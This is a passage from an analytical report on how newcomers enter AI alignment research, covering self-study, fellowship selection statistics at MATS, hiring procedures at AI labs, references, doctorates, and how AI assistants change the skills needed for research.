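A replication that finds something new can help a newcomer who has no publications. Few readers would be interested in a second confirmation that probes work on statements about cities, but they might be interested in a clear account of why probes fail on negated statements. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results. He also believes that newcomers overestimate the standard for a workshop paper, which is reviewed much less strictly than a main conference paper.

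### Time and evidence for self-study

Nanda gives the most specific timetable, with a month of basics, two to four weeks of small projects and then the sprints. If these are 40-hour weeks, the first two stages take up to 320 hours, or about eight months for someone who can spare ten hours a week. He recommends that people who are unsure whether they would enjoy the work try a small project over a weekend, which he expects to teach them more about their fit than reading papers would.

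His former selection process required similar amounts of work. Applicants for winter 2023–24 spent about 10 hours, and no more than 16, on a small open problem. He accepted 30 people into a training phase that ended with a two-week project in pairs, and chose 10 for the main programme based mostly on that project.

Perez describes slower progress, which newcomers may find more reassuring. He says he was bad at implementing ideas quickly about six months into his research career, and he thinks most people can reach a good standard on his criteria with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice.

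All of this is testimony from successful researchers, who may not know what happened to people who followed the same path and gave up. Nanda also reports that fellows with no interpretability experience often publish at a top conference after a few months with him, but they passed a demanding selection process and had an expert supervisor. He considers finding a mentor a major priority, so he doesn't claim that his timetable works as well without one.

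The closest thing to a comparison comes from MATS's summer 2023 programme. Of the 60 fellows, 46% said they might otherwise have spent the summer building their skills independently. In an optional survey by Rocket and colleagues, all 17 respondents said their alternative summer would have been less useful, eight of them "much" less. However, the other 43 fellows did not answer, all the respondents had chosen MATS over their alternative, and some of the alternatives were jobs or mentored research rather than self-study. One fellow said doing real research removed the need to guess which skills mattered. Having to guess may be the main disadvantage of studying alone, and a replication only partly makes up for it, because the paper determines which skills the newcomer practises.

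Nanda's training phase also had 14 auditors, who knew that they could not go on to the main programme. They were free to complete the two-week project, but as far as MATS knows, none did. They may have been busy with jobs or courses, but the case suggests that access to good material isn't enough to make people finish a project. A newcomer working alone could set a deadline and promise to show the result to someone.

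Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Fellowships could follow up with applicants who narrowly missed a place, as Thomas-Walters proposes, and ask whether they went on to study alone, what they did and whether they now work in the field. This would at least reveal the failures that successful researchers' accounts leave out.

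## How organizations assess research skills

Employers and fellowships usually have a few hours, and at most a few weeks, to judge skills that take months or years to develop. Most screen many applicants briefly, then assess a few thoroughly. An application form shows what someone has already done. A coding test, often automated, shows whether they can write working programs within a time limit. A take-home task is longer and more like the job. In a research-taste exercise, applicants evaluate a proposed project. Interviewers can ask applicants to explain their choices, and during a trial project the team they would join can watch them work. Referees report what they saw over months or years.

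### Stages at five organizations

OpenAI's *Interview guide*, METR's *Careers* and UK AISI's *Careers* describe those organizations' own procedures, and ARC set out its stages for theorists in a 2025 job posting. The table's information on Anthropic comes from Hello Interview, which sells interview preparation. Its account covers software engineers, so the stages for researchers may differ.

| Organization | Tests | Interviews | Trials, references and vetting |
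|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Timed coding project for some roles | About an hour of live coding, then more coding, system design and conversations about experience and mission | References at the end |
| OpenAI | One or more of pair coding, take-home projects and technical tests | 4–6 hours with 4–6 people | Possibly references after the final interviews |
| METR | Code screen and take-home work tests | Technical and behavioural | In-person trial of about two days |
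| AISI | One or two, such as a technical interview or take-home coding test | Two to four, including one with leadership | Security vetting for some roles |
| ARC | Three-hour take-home of mathematics and computer science puzzles | 30-minute call and a one-day visit | Visiting position of one to three months |

AISI also lists a research interview for some jobs, for example in UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, which closed in September 2026.

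Organizations differ most in their trials. A ten-week visit to ARC gives both sides about 400 hours to judge each other, compared with about 16 in METR's trial. ARC expected to offer permanent jobs to between a third and half of its visitors. It had only four permanent staff, so one poor hire would have been a fifth of the team. METR pays for its work tests and trials, which makes them easier for people who would have to take unpaid leave.

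Some employers told MATS that three-month fellowships are too short to judge independence, but others wanted four-week trials purely for assessment. They thought these trials would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

### MATS's scoring formula

For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS combined its language model's scores for each empirical applicant into one number:

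composite = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills,

where

technical = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics.

MATS multiplied each applicant's research score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they had chosen, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant, before adding it to the composite score. The composite runs from 0 to 4, which implies that the scores that go into it use the same scale.

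Consider two invented applicants, a physicist with an excellent research record in another field and a master's student who has already studied language models:

| | Physicist | Master's student |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 4 | 3 |
| Relevance multiplier | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| Machine learning engineering | 1 | 3 |
| Software engineering | 3 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 2 |
| Soft skills | 3 | 3 |
| Technical score | 2.2 | 2.8 |

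The physicist's composite is

0.50 × (4 × 0.60) + 0.35 × 2.2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.20 + 0.77 + 0.45 = 2.42,

and the student's is

0.50 × 3 + 0.35 × 2.8 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.50 + 0.98 + 0.45 = 2.93.

Without the discount, the physicist would have scored 3.22 and come out ahead. The empirical applicants who reached the final stage averaged about 2.5, so the discount moves the physicist from well above that average to slightly below it.

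A top score in machine learning engineering would raise the physicist's composite to about 2.95, and a change of label from "distant" to "adjacent" would raise it to 2.92. Someone in this position might therefore gain about as much from one modest project on language models as from mastering machine learning engineering.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the discount some support. Trying other multipliers raised AUC by less than 0.01 when predicting which applicants a stream would rank. But apart from some applicants whom MATS advanced specially, the streams saw only those whose discounted scores were high enough to advance. Mentors may also prefer familiar backgrounds for the same reasons that MATS does. The test shows that the discount fits mentors' choices, but not that physicists do worse research.

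MATS chose the weights by judgement as well. It also calculated which weights would best predict the rankings: 0.57 for research, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering, 0.05 for soft skills and 0 for machine learning engineering. With these weights, the physicist scores 2.89 and the student 2.77, even with the discount. The fitted weights reached an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.67 for MATS's own, but the confidence intervals overlap and MATS tested the fitted weights on the same data it used to fit them. Giving all five scores equal weight did as well as MATS's formula. The data give little basis for choosing among these schemes, although the choice would decide which of the two applicants ranks higher.

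### What the scores predicted

The table compares MATS's selection measures with decisions made during selection and, where possible, with work done outside it:

| Measure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding test | Admission, cohorts 7, 8 and 9 | AUC 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78 |
| Coding test | Mentor ratings, same cohorts | Correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02 |
| All application features together | Mentor ratings, same cohorts | 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance explained |
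| Composite | Ranking by a stream, final stage of cohort 10 | AUC 0.68 |
| Research-taste test | Ranking by a stream, cohort 10 | AUC 0.63 |
| Composite | Outside five-hour take-home, cohort 10 | Correlation of +0.05 |

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found, three times in a row, that a test from the company CodeSignal predicted who was admitted but not how mentors later rated them. Reviewers could see the scores, so the test may have predicted admission partly by influencing it. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight for the next cohort.

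Two of the variance figures, 34% and 26%, are probably well above the true values. They exceed the 25% that MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives as the maximum, but they come from the later cohorts, which had only 67 and 55 fellows and at least seven features, including education and publication record. Seven features unrelated to the ratings would still appear to explain 11% to 13% of the variance in cohorts that small, because a calculation with that many inputs can partly fit noise.

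The research-taste test asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 26 of the 55 people whose answers exceeded expectations and 6 of the 50 whose answers fell below them. Among the same people, the composite predicted rankings about as well as the taste test did (AUC 0.62). The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so using both should work better than using either alone. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the taste test raised the AUC by 0.045, but the interval around that gain just includes zero. The coding test added 0.011.

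Governance applicants took a writing test instead. The 16 applicants ranked by streams and the 66 unranked applicants both averaged 3.2, according to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, although the accompanying text says that ranked applicants scored visibly higher.

Taste is also hard to grade, because experts disagree about it. Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers compare AI-written research proposals for *TASTE*, a benchmark of research judgement. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on the better proposal 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% after they had discussed their disagreements in pairs and the team had kept only judgements made with strong confidence. It was about 80% when the first judge had also scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. One model wrote all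 the proposals, so they may have differed less than applicants' answers do. Still, a single grader probably can't rank two similar answers reliably, and a selection team would do better to use a taste test to find the clearly good and clearly bad ones.

A stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI set its own five-hour research engineering take-home, which 87 applicants completed. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no relationship between these applicants' composite scores and their take-home results. But the 95% interval runs from −0.17 to +0.26, so the study could have missed a modest relationship.

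### Range restriction

All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so their scores were more alike than those of the whole pool. As with the mentor ratings, this weakens any correlation. Statisticians call it range restriction. If a score correlates at ρ with performance in the whole pool, and selection on that score reduces its spread to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation among those selected is

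r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²).

For ρ = 0.40 and u = 0.4, this gives

r = 0.16 / √(1 − 0.16 + 0.0256) = 0.16 / 0.930 ≈ 0.17.

When an organization takes only the top tenth of applicants by a bell-shaped score, the spread of scores among those selected is about 40% of the spread among all applicants. A useful test would then look nearly useless, and a study would need about 260 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining correlation. The result for the outside take-home is compatible with a correlation of 0.17, so it is little evidence of whether the composite is useful.

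The coding-test results are harder to explain this way. The average correlation across the three cohorts, weighted by size, is about −0.09, with a 95% interval from about −0.23 to +0.05, well below 0.17. MATS also did not select on the coding test alone, so selection probably narrowed the spread of scores less than in the example.

Selection can also hide a real benefit of coding skill. Someone admitted despite a poor coding score must have impressed reviewers with something else, so among those admitted, weaker coders will tend to be stronger in other respects. The mentor ratings fit this explanation. Coding scores correlated negatively with ratings of commitment to the programme's purpose in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), and being good at programming is unlikely to make people less committed. MATS could test this by admitting a few people at random from just below the coding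 cut-off and comparing their ratings with those of the other participants.

Hiring research in other fields gives a rough standard for comparison. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-estimated how strongly common hiring methods correlate with job performance. The correlation was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a set scale. It was 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, 0.33 for work samples, 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. An influential 1998 summary had given 0.51 for cognitive ability. The new figure is lower mainly because earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, the narrower spread of scores among people who were hired. A later analysis limited to studies from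 this century (Sackett and colleagues, 2024) estimated the correlation for cognitive ability tests at 0.22.

With a correlation of 0.42, someone in the top half of interview scores would have only about a 64% chance of being in the top half of performers. These averages cover jobs mostly outside research, but they support the methods that METR, AISI and OpenAI already use, provided the interviews are structured. They also suggest why a take-home task that resembles the work might predict performance better than a general coding test, which measures one part of that work.

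### AI use and tests that AI can pass

A take-home test now partly measures the AI system an applicant uses. Fortune (2025) reported that in spring 2025 Anthropic asked applicants not to use AI when applying, because it wanted to "evaluate your non-AI-assisted communication skills". Anthropic soon relaxed this request. Its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) lets applicants use AI to refine a first draft but not to invent experiences. They must complete take-homes and live interviews without AI unless Anthropic says otherwise. AISI also lets applicants use AI for support, but it may withdraw applications that present AI-generated ideas or experiences as the applicant's own.

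Enforcing such rules is difficult. MATS ran its 2026 applications through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their views on AI risk was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation appeared to be their own. The analysis cannot show whether reviewers penalised the style or whether weaker applicants relied more on AI. MATS also warns of false positives, especially for people who write in a second language and use AI only to edit. A reviewer who trusted Pangram could therefore reject an applicant for using AI to edit, which Anthropic encourages.

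The problem is clearer on the taste test, where the 24 applicants MATS marked as having cheated with AI averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4. Streams still ranked three of the 24.

Organizations can also rewrite the test. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes how Anthropic did this for performance engineers, who make model training and inference run faster. The job is not alignment research, but the same problem affects any coding task. The original take-home gave candidates four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip. More than 1,000 people have taken versions of the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its performance team.

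By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude. The next model, Claude Opus 4, beat almost every human within the time limit. For the second version, Hume cut the time limit to two hours and started the task at the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score.

He considered banning AI but did not want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because engineers use AI at work. Asking candidates to beat Claude by a wide margin would not have worked, because people spend about half of the two hours reading the problem, so someone steering Claude would always be catching up with what it had just done. His first replacement was a version of one of the hardest problems he had solved at Anthropic. Claude solved it after thinking for longer, probably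 because many engineers had written about similar problems.

The test that Opus 4.5 failed consists of puzzles in a tiny, deliberately strange programming language. Candidates may use AI and must decide for themselves whether to spend time building debugging tools. Hume's early impression is that scores match the quality of candidates' earlier work, which is encouraging, but he regrets losing the realism of the first test. If work samples predict performance because they resemble the work, unusual puzzles may resist AI but predict performance less well. Anthropic has released several models since Opus 4.5, so the puzzles may not have stayed hard for AI for long.

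### References and insiders

References do not have this weakness, since a referee has seen the person work for months. Employers prefer references to publications partly because they have few senior people to supervise newcomers, so a bad hire takes up scarce supervision time. They give little weight to ordinary academic letters because, as MATS puts it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

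Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates could do a job well. If professors praise all 10 and also 80 of the other 90, a praised candidate has an 11% chance of being one of the 10, up from 10% without the praise. A researcher who has supervised many fellows might give a top rating to 6 of the 10 and only 5 of the others, so a candidate with that rating has a 55% chance. The researcher's rating is more useful because employers know how often the researcher gives it and how well people who received it have done. The structured evaluations that employers want from mentors would make both easier to judge.

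MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of the rest. The second figure rises to 8.9% without the 412 people who had no categorized referee, many of whom had dropped out early. Among empirical applicants who reached the final stage, having a referee from an AI safety organization predicted ranking only weakly, with an AUC of 0.57.

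Referee type is linked even more weakly to later performance. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that in cohort 9, mentors gave the 32 fellows who had a referee from an AI safety organization an average of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 an average of 7.31. Adding this information to reviewers' scores did not improve predictions of mentors' ratings. Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, against 7.67 for the others, although such referees were associated with a higher chance of ranking in cohort 10. These differences are small. The data record only where the referee works, so they cannot show whether a strong endorsement from a trusted researcher predicts good work, as employers claim.

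The objection to relying on references is that they favour insiders, because a person must already have worked with a known researcher to get a reference from one. Among MATS's 2026 applicants, 11% had a referee at an AI safety organization, but this group made up 26% of the applicants whom streams ranked. MATS has described its selection as a "chain of trust", in which it picks advisors, who pick mentors, who pick fellows. This lets MATS support research that its staff cannot judge themselves, but a mistaken preference at the top can also affect which mentors and fellows are picked. Referrals within companies raise a similar concern. Sale (2025), an outside career adviser, says in *How to get (and ace) interviews at OpenAI!* that OpenAI's recruiters review the résumé of anyone an employee refers. OpenAI itself says that it is not "credential-driven".

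Organizations also ask for references at different stages. OpenAI may ask for them after the final interviews, when candidates have already had a chance to show their skills. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's safety fellowship requires letters with the application, but no particular degree. An applicant writing as Fail. Learn. Repeat. (2025) says in *I failed my Anthropic interview* that Anthropic's fellowship also asked for referees. Programmes for newcomers may therefore rely on references earlier than ordinary jobs do.

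Tests are the main way for people without contacts to get around this. Hume says his take-home was especially valuable for candidates with little on paper, and that several of Anthropic's best performance engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree. ARC's three-hour puzzles give a similar chance to mathematicians who have never met an alignment researcher. If employers stop trusting tests, they are likely to rely even more on people they know, so the loss of reliable take-homes is a problem of fairness as well as accuracy. Paid, in-person trials like METR's would be harder to pass with hidden help and do not require a famous referee, but each one takes two days of senior researchers' scarce time.

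## Which backgrounds succeed

Success in alignment research can mean passing an organization's tests, earning high ratings from a mentor, publishing papers, finding a job in the field, or changing what other researchers and AI companies do. Most public data come from MATS, and they cover admission, ratings, publications and jobs but include little about influence. The data on ratings, publications and jobs describe only people whom a programme had already selected, so they don't show how a typical physicist or programmer would do in alignment research.

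These measures of success are only weakly correlated. MATS fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds that these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. Their correlations with whether the fellow later published were +0.08, −0.03 and +0.04. With 72 to 100 fellows per cohort, most of these figures could easily be due to chance. People from a given background may therefore do well on one measure but only average on another.

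### What became of MATS alumni

In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows answered a survey, and MATS analysed the answers of 106. People who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey, and MATS warns that its results are probably too favourable. MATS also tracks alumni publications separately, which makes it possible to check one of the answers. The table converts the survey's percentages into numbers of people:

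| Cohort | Survey respondents who had published | Tracked fellows who had published |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 22 of 30 (73%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 12 of 33 (36%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |

The survey's figure was far too high for cohort 5 but about right for cohorts 6 and 7. The tracker gives a higher figure than the survey for cohort 8, probably because it includes later papers. About three-quarters of fellows therefore publish something within a couple of years, although the median for most groups was only one or two papers.

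The survey's employment figures are less useful. Among the 18 respondents from the latest group, 94% supposedly worked at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company, so nearly everyone would have to belong to both categories. MATS's own summary gives a lower figure for AI safety organizations, 50–80% or more.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a different MATS figure: 80% of alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded their own organizations in the field. A separate count of more than 600 alumni from nine fellowships gave a similar share. Żurek is cautious about that count, partly because the person who compiled it listed several reasons to doubt it. MATS is also unusually prestigious, and short or remote programmes may place fewer of their fellows.

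The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was increased research or technical skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a mentor's reference (21) and individual support from MATS staff (13). Yet MATS concludes in its commentary that connections and credentials dominate and that people named skill less often. That is true only if the résumé, connections and reference answers are counted together, which gives 75 mentions. All the answers add up to 126, more than the number of respondents, so some people gave several and the 75 mentions may come from far fewer people. The answers also show only what alumni believe helped them. Still, whether skill or connections and credentials helped more matters to someone deciding whether to study alone, since self-study can build skill but cannot provide a mentor's reference.

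### Publication record and repeat applications

MATS calls an applicant's publication record the most consistent signal it has found and recommends continuing to score it. The evidence is thinner than the recommendation suggests, because reviewers scored publication records separately only from cohort 8. In cohorts 8 and 9, the score contributed more than any other feature to predictions of who would publish after the programme, according to MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* MATS calls this unsurprising, since people who have published before tend to publish again.

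The reported AUCs overstate how well the application features predict publishing. Together, the features reached an AUC of 0.78 for 21 fellows from cohort 8 and 0.75 for 87 fellows from cohort 9, but MATS tested each model on the same fellows it had used to fit it. Seven features unrelated to publishing, tested this way, would typically reach an AUC of about 0.8 with 21 people and 0.7 with 87. Fellows from cohort 9 had also had only about six months to publish, and 13 had done so.

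The evidence that background predicts mentors' ratings is even weaker. MATS found no application feature that strongly predicted these ratings in all three cohorts it examined, though it gives "research independence" as an example of a promising score. It concludes that reviewers can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking applicants within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

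Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programmes in which students earn both a medical degree and a PhD. No measure in the applications, alone or in combination, predicted how students performed, how much research they later did or where they chose to work, even when the researchers compared only the top and bottom fifths. In a more detailed dataset, publications during the PhD did not predict whether graduates ended up in the kinds of workplace that the researchers considered favourable. As at MATS, the study covered only people who were admitted, which can hide a measure's real predictive value. The results are still a reason to doubt that a few early papers predict much about a whole career.

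Applying again seems to go well. In summer 2026, 567 applicants said that they had applied to MATS before, and MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares them with 1,633 newcomers:

| | Returning applicants | First-time applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by at least one stream | 86 of 567 (15.2%) | 102 of 1,633 (6.2%) |
| Ranked, among empirical applicants at the final stage | 72 of 278 (25.9%) | 75 of 513 (14.6%) |
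| Average composite score at the final stage | 2.51 | 2.44 |

MATS says that most of returning applicants' advantage comes from passing the earlier stages, and that mentors do not view them very differently from other applicants. Its figures only partly support this. At the final stage, returning applicants were still 1.8 times as likely to be ranked, down from 2.4 times in the whole pool, even though the two groups' composite scores were almost the same. Mentors seem to have noticed something that the composite score did not measure.

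Selection, rather than improvement, may explain what they noticed. Rejected applicants whose work had not progressed may never have tried again, and those who came close the first time had more reason to. The form had no questions about which cohort people had applied to or how far they got. A rejected applicant can at least conclude that one rejection does not count heavily against a second attempt.

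### What programmes require

Published entry rules show which backgrounds programmes are willing to consider:

| Programme | Degree | Other requirements or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | None required | No earlier machine learning or papers needed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026) | No particular credential | Reference letters |
| Anthropic Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship | PhD, finished or in progress, or equivalent research experience | Daily use of Claude and Claude Code |
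| Anthropic STEM Fellowship | PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | Several years' experience; machine learning helpful |
| OpenAI Residency, research track (2022) | None stated | Record of achievement in another field |

The programmes that train people for safety research have the loosest formal entry requirements. The two programmes that ask for a doctorate recruit experts to find where Claude reasons badly in their subjects and help improve it, so they select for knowledge applicants already have. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that datasets and evaluations from an earlier group of more than 20 STEM fellows are now used in Claude's training.

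Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek, even though their entry rules are loose. Anthropic says it cares much more about the ability to do research than about credentials, and that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity. Anthropic does not publish how many applicants came from each field, so readers cannot compare a physicist's chances with a programmer's.

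The Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has now had more than 200. In an advertisement for someone to run it, Anthropic wrote that this and similar programmes had recently produced most of its Alignment Science team's new hires and papers. Anthropic said in an earlier advertisement that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer, and it now says that over 35% of past fellows joined the company to work full-time on AI safety. The lower figure may not mean a decline, because some people turn offers down.

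The publication figures are also hard to compare. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* repeats Anthropic's earlier statement that over 80% of the fellows in one cohort produced papers, while the current figure for all fellows is over 65%. Anthropic may have chosen an especially good cohort for the earlier figure, and the newest fellows may not have finished their papers.

OpenAI's older programmes show that this kind of recruitment can work on a large scale. When it announced its Residency, OpenAI said its mentorship programmes had led to more than 20 full-time hires in three years, a sixth of its technical staff at the time. One former participant, Jonathan Ward, was returning as a researcher on its alignment team, and he credited the programme with helping him acquire research taste and reach interesting questions much faster. OpenAI chose whom to quote, and the other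 participants it quoted had gone into general AI work.

There is little data on how people from other sciences perform. MATS's formula discounts research experience in distant fields, as in the earlier example of the physicist. But in cohort 9, before that formula existed, the nine fellows with an academic referee from a science outside AI had the highest average rating of any group in MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. They averaged 7.90, against 7.38 for everyone else. Based on the spread of ratings MATS reports, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.44 points. The difference could therefore easily be luck, but it doesn't support the idea that outsiders do worse once admitted.

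### How much experience is enough

The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours think one to three years' experience and a short course can be enough. This seems to contradict employers who told MATS they need people who require little supervision.

The two claims are mostly about different jobs. The 80,000 Hours respondents excluded technical research when they described how much knowledge of AI a capable person needs. For policy roles, they counted activities such as reading widely, building relationships and contributing to public consultations as experience. MATS talked mainly to technical organizations, where a senior researcher may have to check each experiment that a beginner runs.

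Advertised jobs look closer to MATS's account. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. The count is small, covers all kinds of jobs, and leaves out organizations without a public feed of vacancies. It also treats roles that require three years of experience as closed to beginners, although some of the people the 80,000 Hours respondents had in mind could qualify for them.

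Few people have more than five years of experience in AI safety, so employers accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere, according to BlueDot's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. An engineer with eight years at a software company and three months of alignment research could qualify, because the engineer needs little supervision in writing code and has recent experience of the field. A graduate with the same three months would not. The need for senior people also creates opportunities for those who are better at management than at experiments. Research managers are particularly hard to find, and Żurek argues that a great one does not have to be a great researcher.

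Fellowships are the main exception to the demand for independence, since they exist to supervise people. But Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical fellowships in 2026. If organizations keep hiring mostly people who need little help, many of those fellows will have to show elsewhere that they can work independently before they find a research job.

### Whether a doctorate helps

A doctorate gives someone several years of practice at choosing and finishing research projects, and usually leaves them with papers and a referee who knows their work well. Employers say they lack evidence of these things after a three-month fellowship. Some jobs come close to requiring a doctorate. Timaeus prefers one for its theorists, and AISI asks its virologists for a PhD or equivalent experience.

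For experimental work on language models, no public data show an advantage. Level of education was among the features that MATS used to predict mentors' ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, and it was not a consistently strong predictor. However, the samples were too small to rule out a useful effect. Suppose that 17 of 60 fellows had doctorates, in line with the 28% of cohort 9 applicants at doctoral level. Mentors' ratings average about 7.3 out of 10, with roughly 30% of fellows at 8 or above, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.25. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be

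1.25 × √(1/17 + 1/43) ≈ 0.36 points,

so a cohort of this size would reliably detect only an advantage of about one point. A real advantage of half a point would usually go unnoticed.

The trend among applicants is also unclear. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share of applicants at doctoral level rising from 20% in cohort 6 to 28% in cohort 9, while the share with a bachelor's degree falls from 44% to 35%. MATS's commentary describes the opposite trend. The doctoral share then drops to 8% in cohort 10, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may be a data error.

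The main argument against starting a doctorate is the time it takes. Someone who can already write good code could spend those years on several projects with different mentors, and could change direction with the field more easily than a doctoral student. The benefit of a doctorate also depends on the supervisor. A student who designs experiments, gets detailed criticism and publishes will have strong evidence of independence, but one who spends five years on a small part of a professor's project may have less evidence of it than an engineer who has run their own research in the evenings.

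A doctorate makes sense for theoretical work, for a subject such as virology, or for the chance to work with a particular supervisor. A capable programmer who wants to run experiments on language models has little reason to do one only for the title. People who already have a doctorate in another science mainly need to show that their research skills carry over.

### Separating training from selection

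Anthropic hired 35% of its fellows, but it is hard to tell how much the programme contributed to that. Four months of supervised work both trains fellows and lets the company assess them, and either could explain the hiring rate.

Thomas-Walters proposes following up narrowly rejected applicants, which would help if the comparison is made at the right cut-off. For MATS in summer 2026, that means comparing the lowest-ranked people who received one of the 120 offers with the 63 people on the waiting list. Comparing people just above and just below the composite score needed to reach the streams would reveal almost nothing about the programme. Streams almost never ranked people near the bottom of the 600 or so who advanced, so hardly anyone on either side of that score got in.

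Such a study would still be small. If about half of each group worked in AI safety two years later, the standard error of the difference between 120 fellows and 63 waitlisted applicants would be

√(0.25/120 + 0.25/63) ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 percentage points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points, and would probably miss a difference of 10. Combining several cohorts would help, as would giving both groups the same research task a year later, since a graded score carries more information than whether someone has a job.

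The streams would also have judged the waitlisted applicants slightly weaker to begin with. A stream could remove this difference by drawing lots whenever it could not decide between two applicants for one place, then following both. With 20 such pairs in each of five cohorts, the study could reliably detect a gap of about 20 points. Some mentors would probably object to giving up a choice, but they would give it up only where they had no firm preference.

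Even a lottery would measure the benefit of a place at MATS over a person's next best option, rather than over no training at all. That is also the comparison an applicant with several offers needs. About a quarter of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so some people in the comparison group would get into a later cohort, and others would join a different fellowship. A similar study of doctorates would be much harder, because it would have to follow people for five years or more and few people would let a lottery decide whether they started a doctorate.

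## How AI coding and research assistants change the skills needed

Someone who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish in about 2031, so its value depends partly on which skills people will still need then. AI agents already write code, run experiments and draft papers. Some people conclude that skill in implementing and running experiments will become less valuable and judgment more valuable. Others reply that researchers learn judgment by doing that work, so those who skip the practice will have weaker judgment later. One can also argue that AI will take over judgment too.

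### What assistants do at each stage of research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two whole research projects. Each began with the central question of a NeurIPS conference submission that was not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of API credit per project and GPUs for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

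The agents did well at the early and technical stages. Their literature reviews impressed the reviewers, although the finished papers cited only 16 and 36 works, compared with 52 and 69 in the originals. The agents did all the engineering, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every error they ran into, including one that kept crashing four rented GPU machines. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not fix.

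The agents' analysis was uneven. One agent caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its main finding. But after several of its detection methods failed, it argued that no method of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". The papers were also poorly written. Both exceeded the page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text, while the original paper had 15.

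Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

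Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single result.

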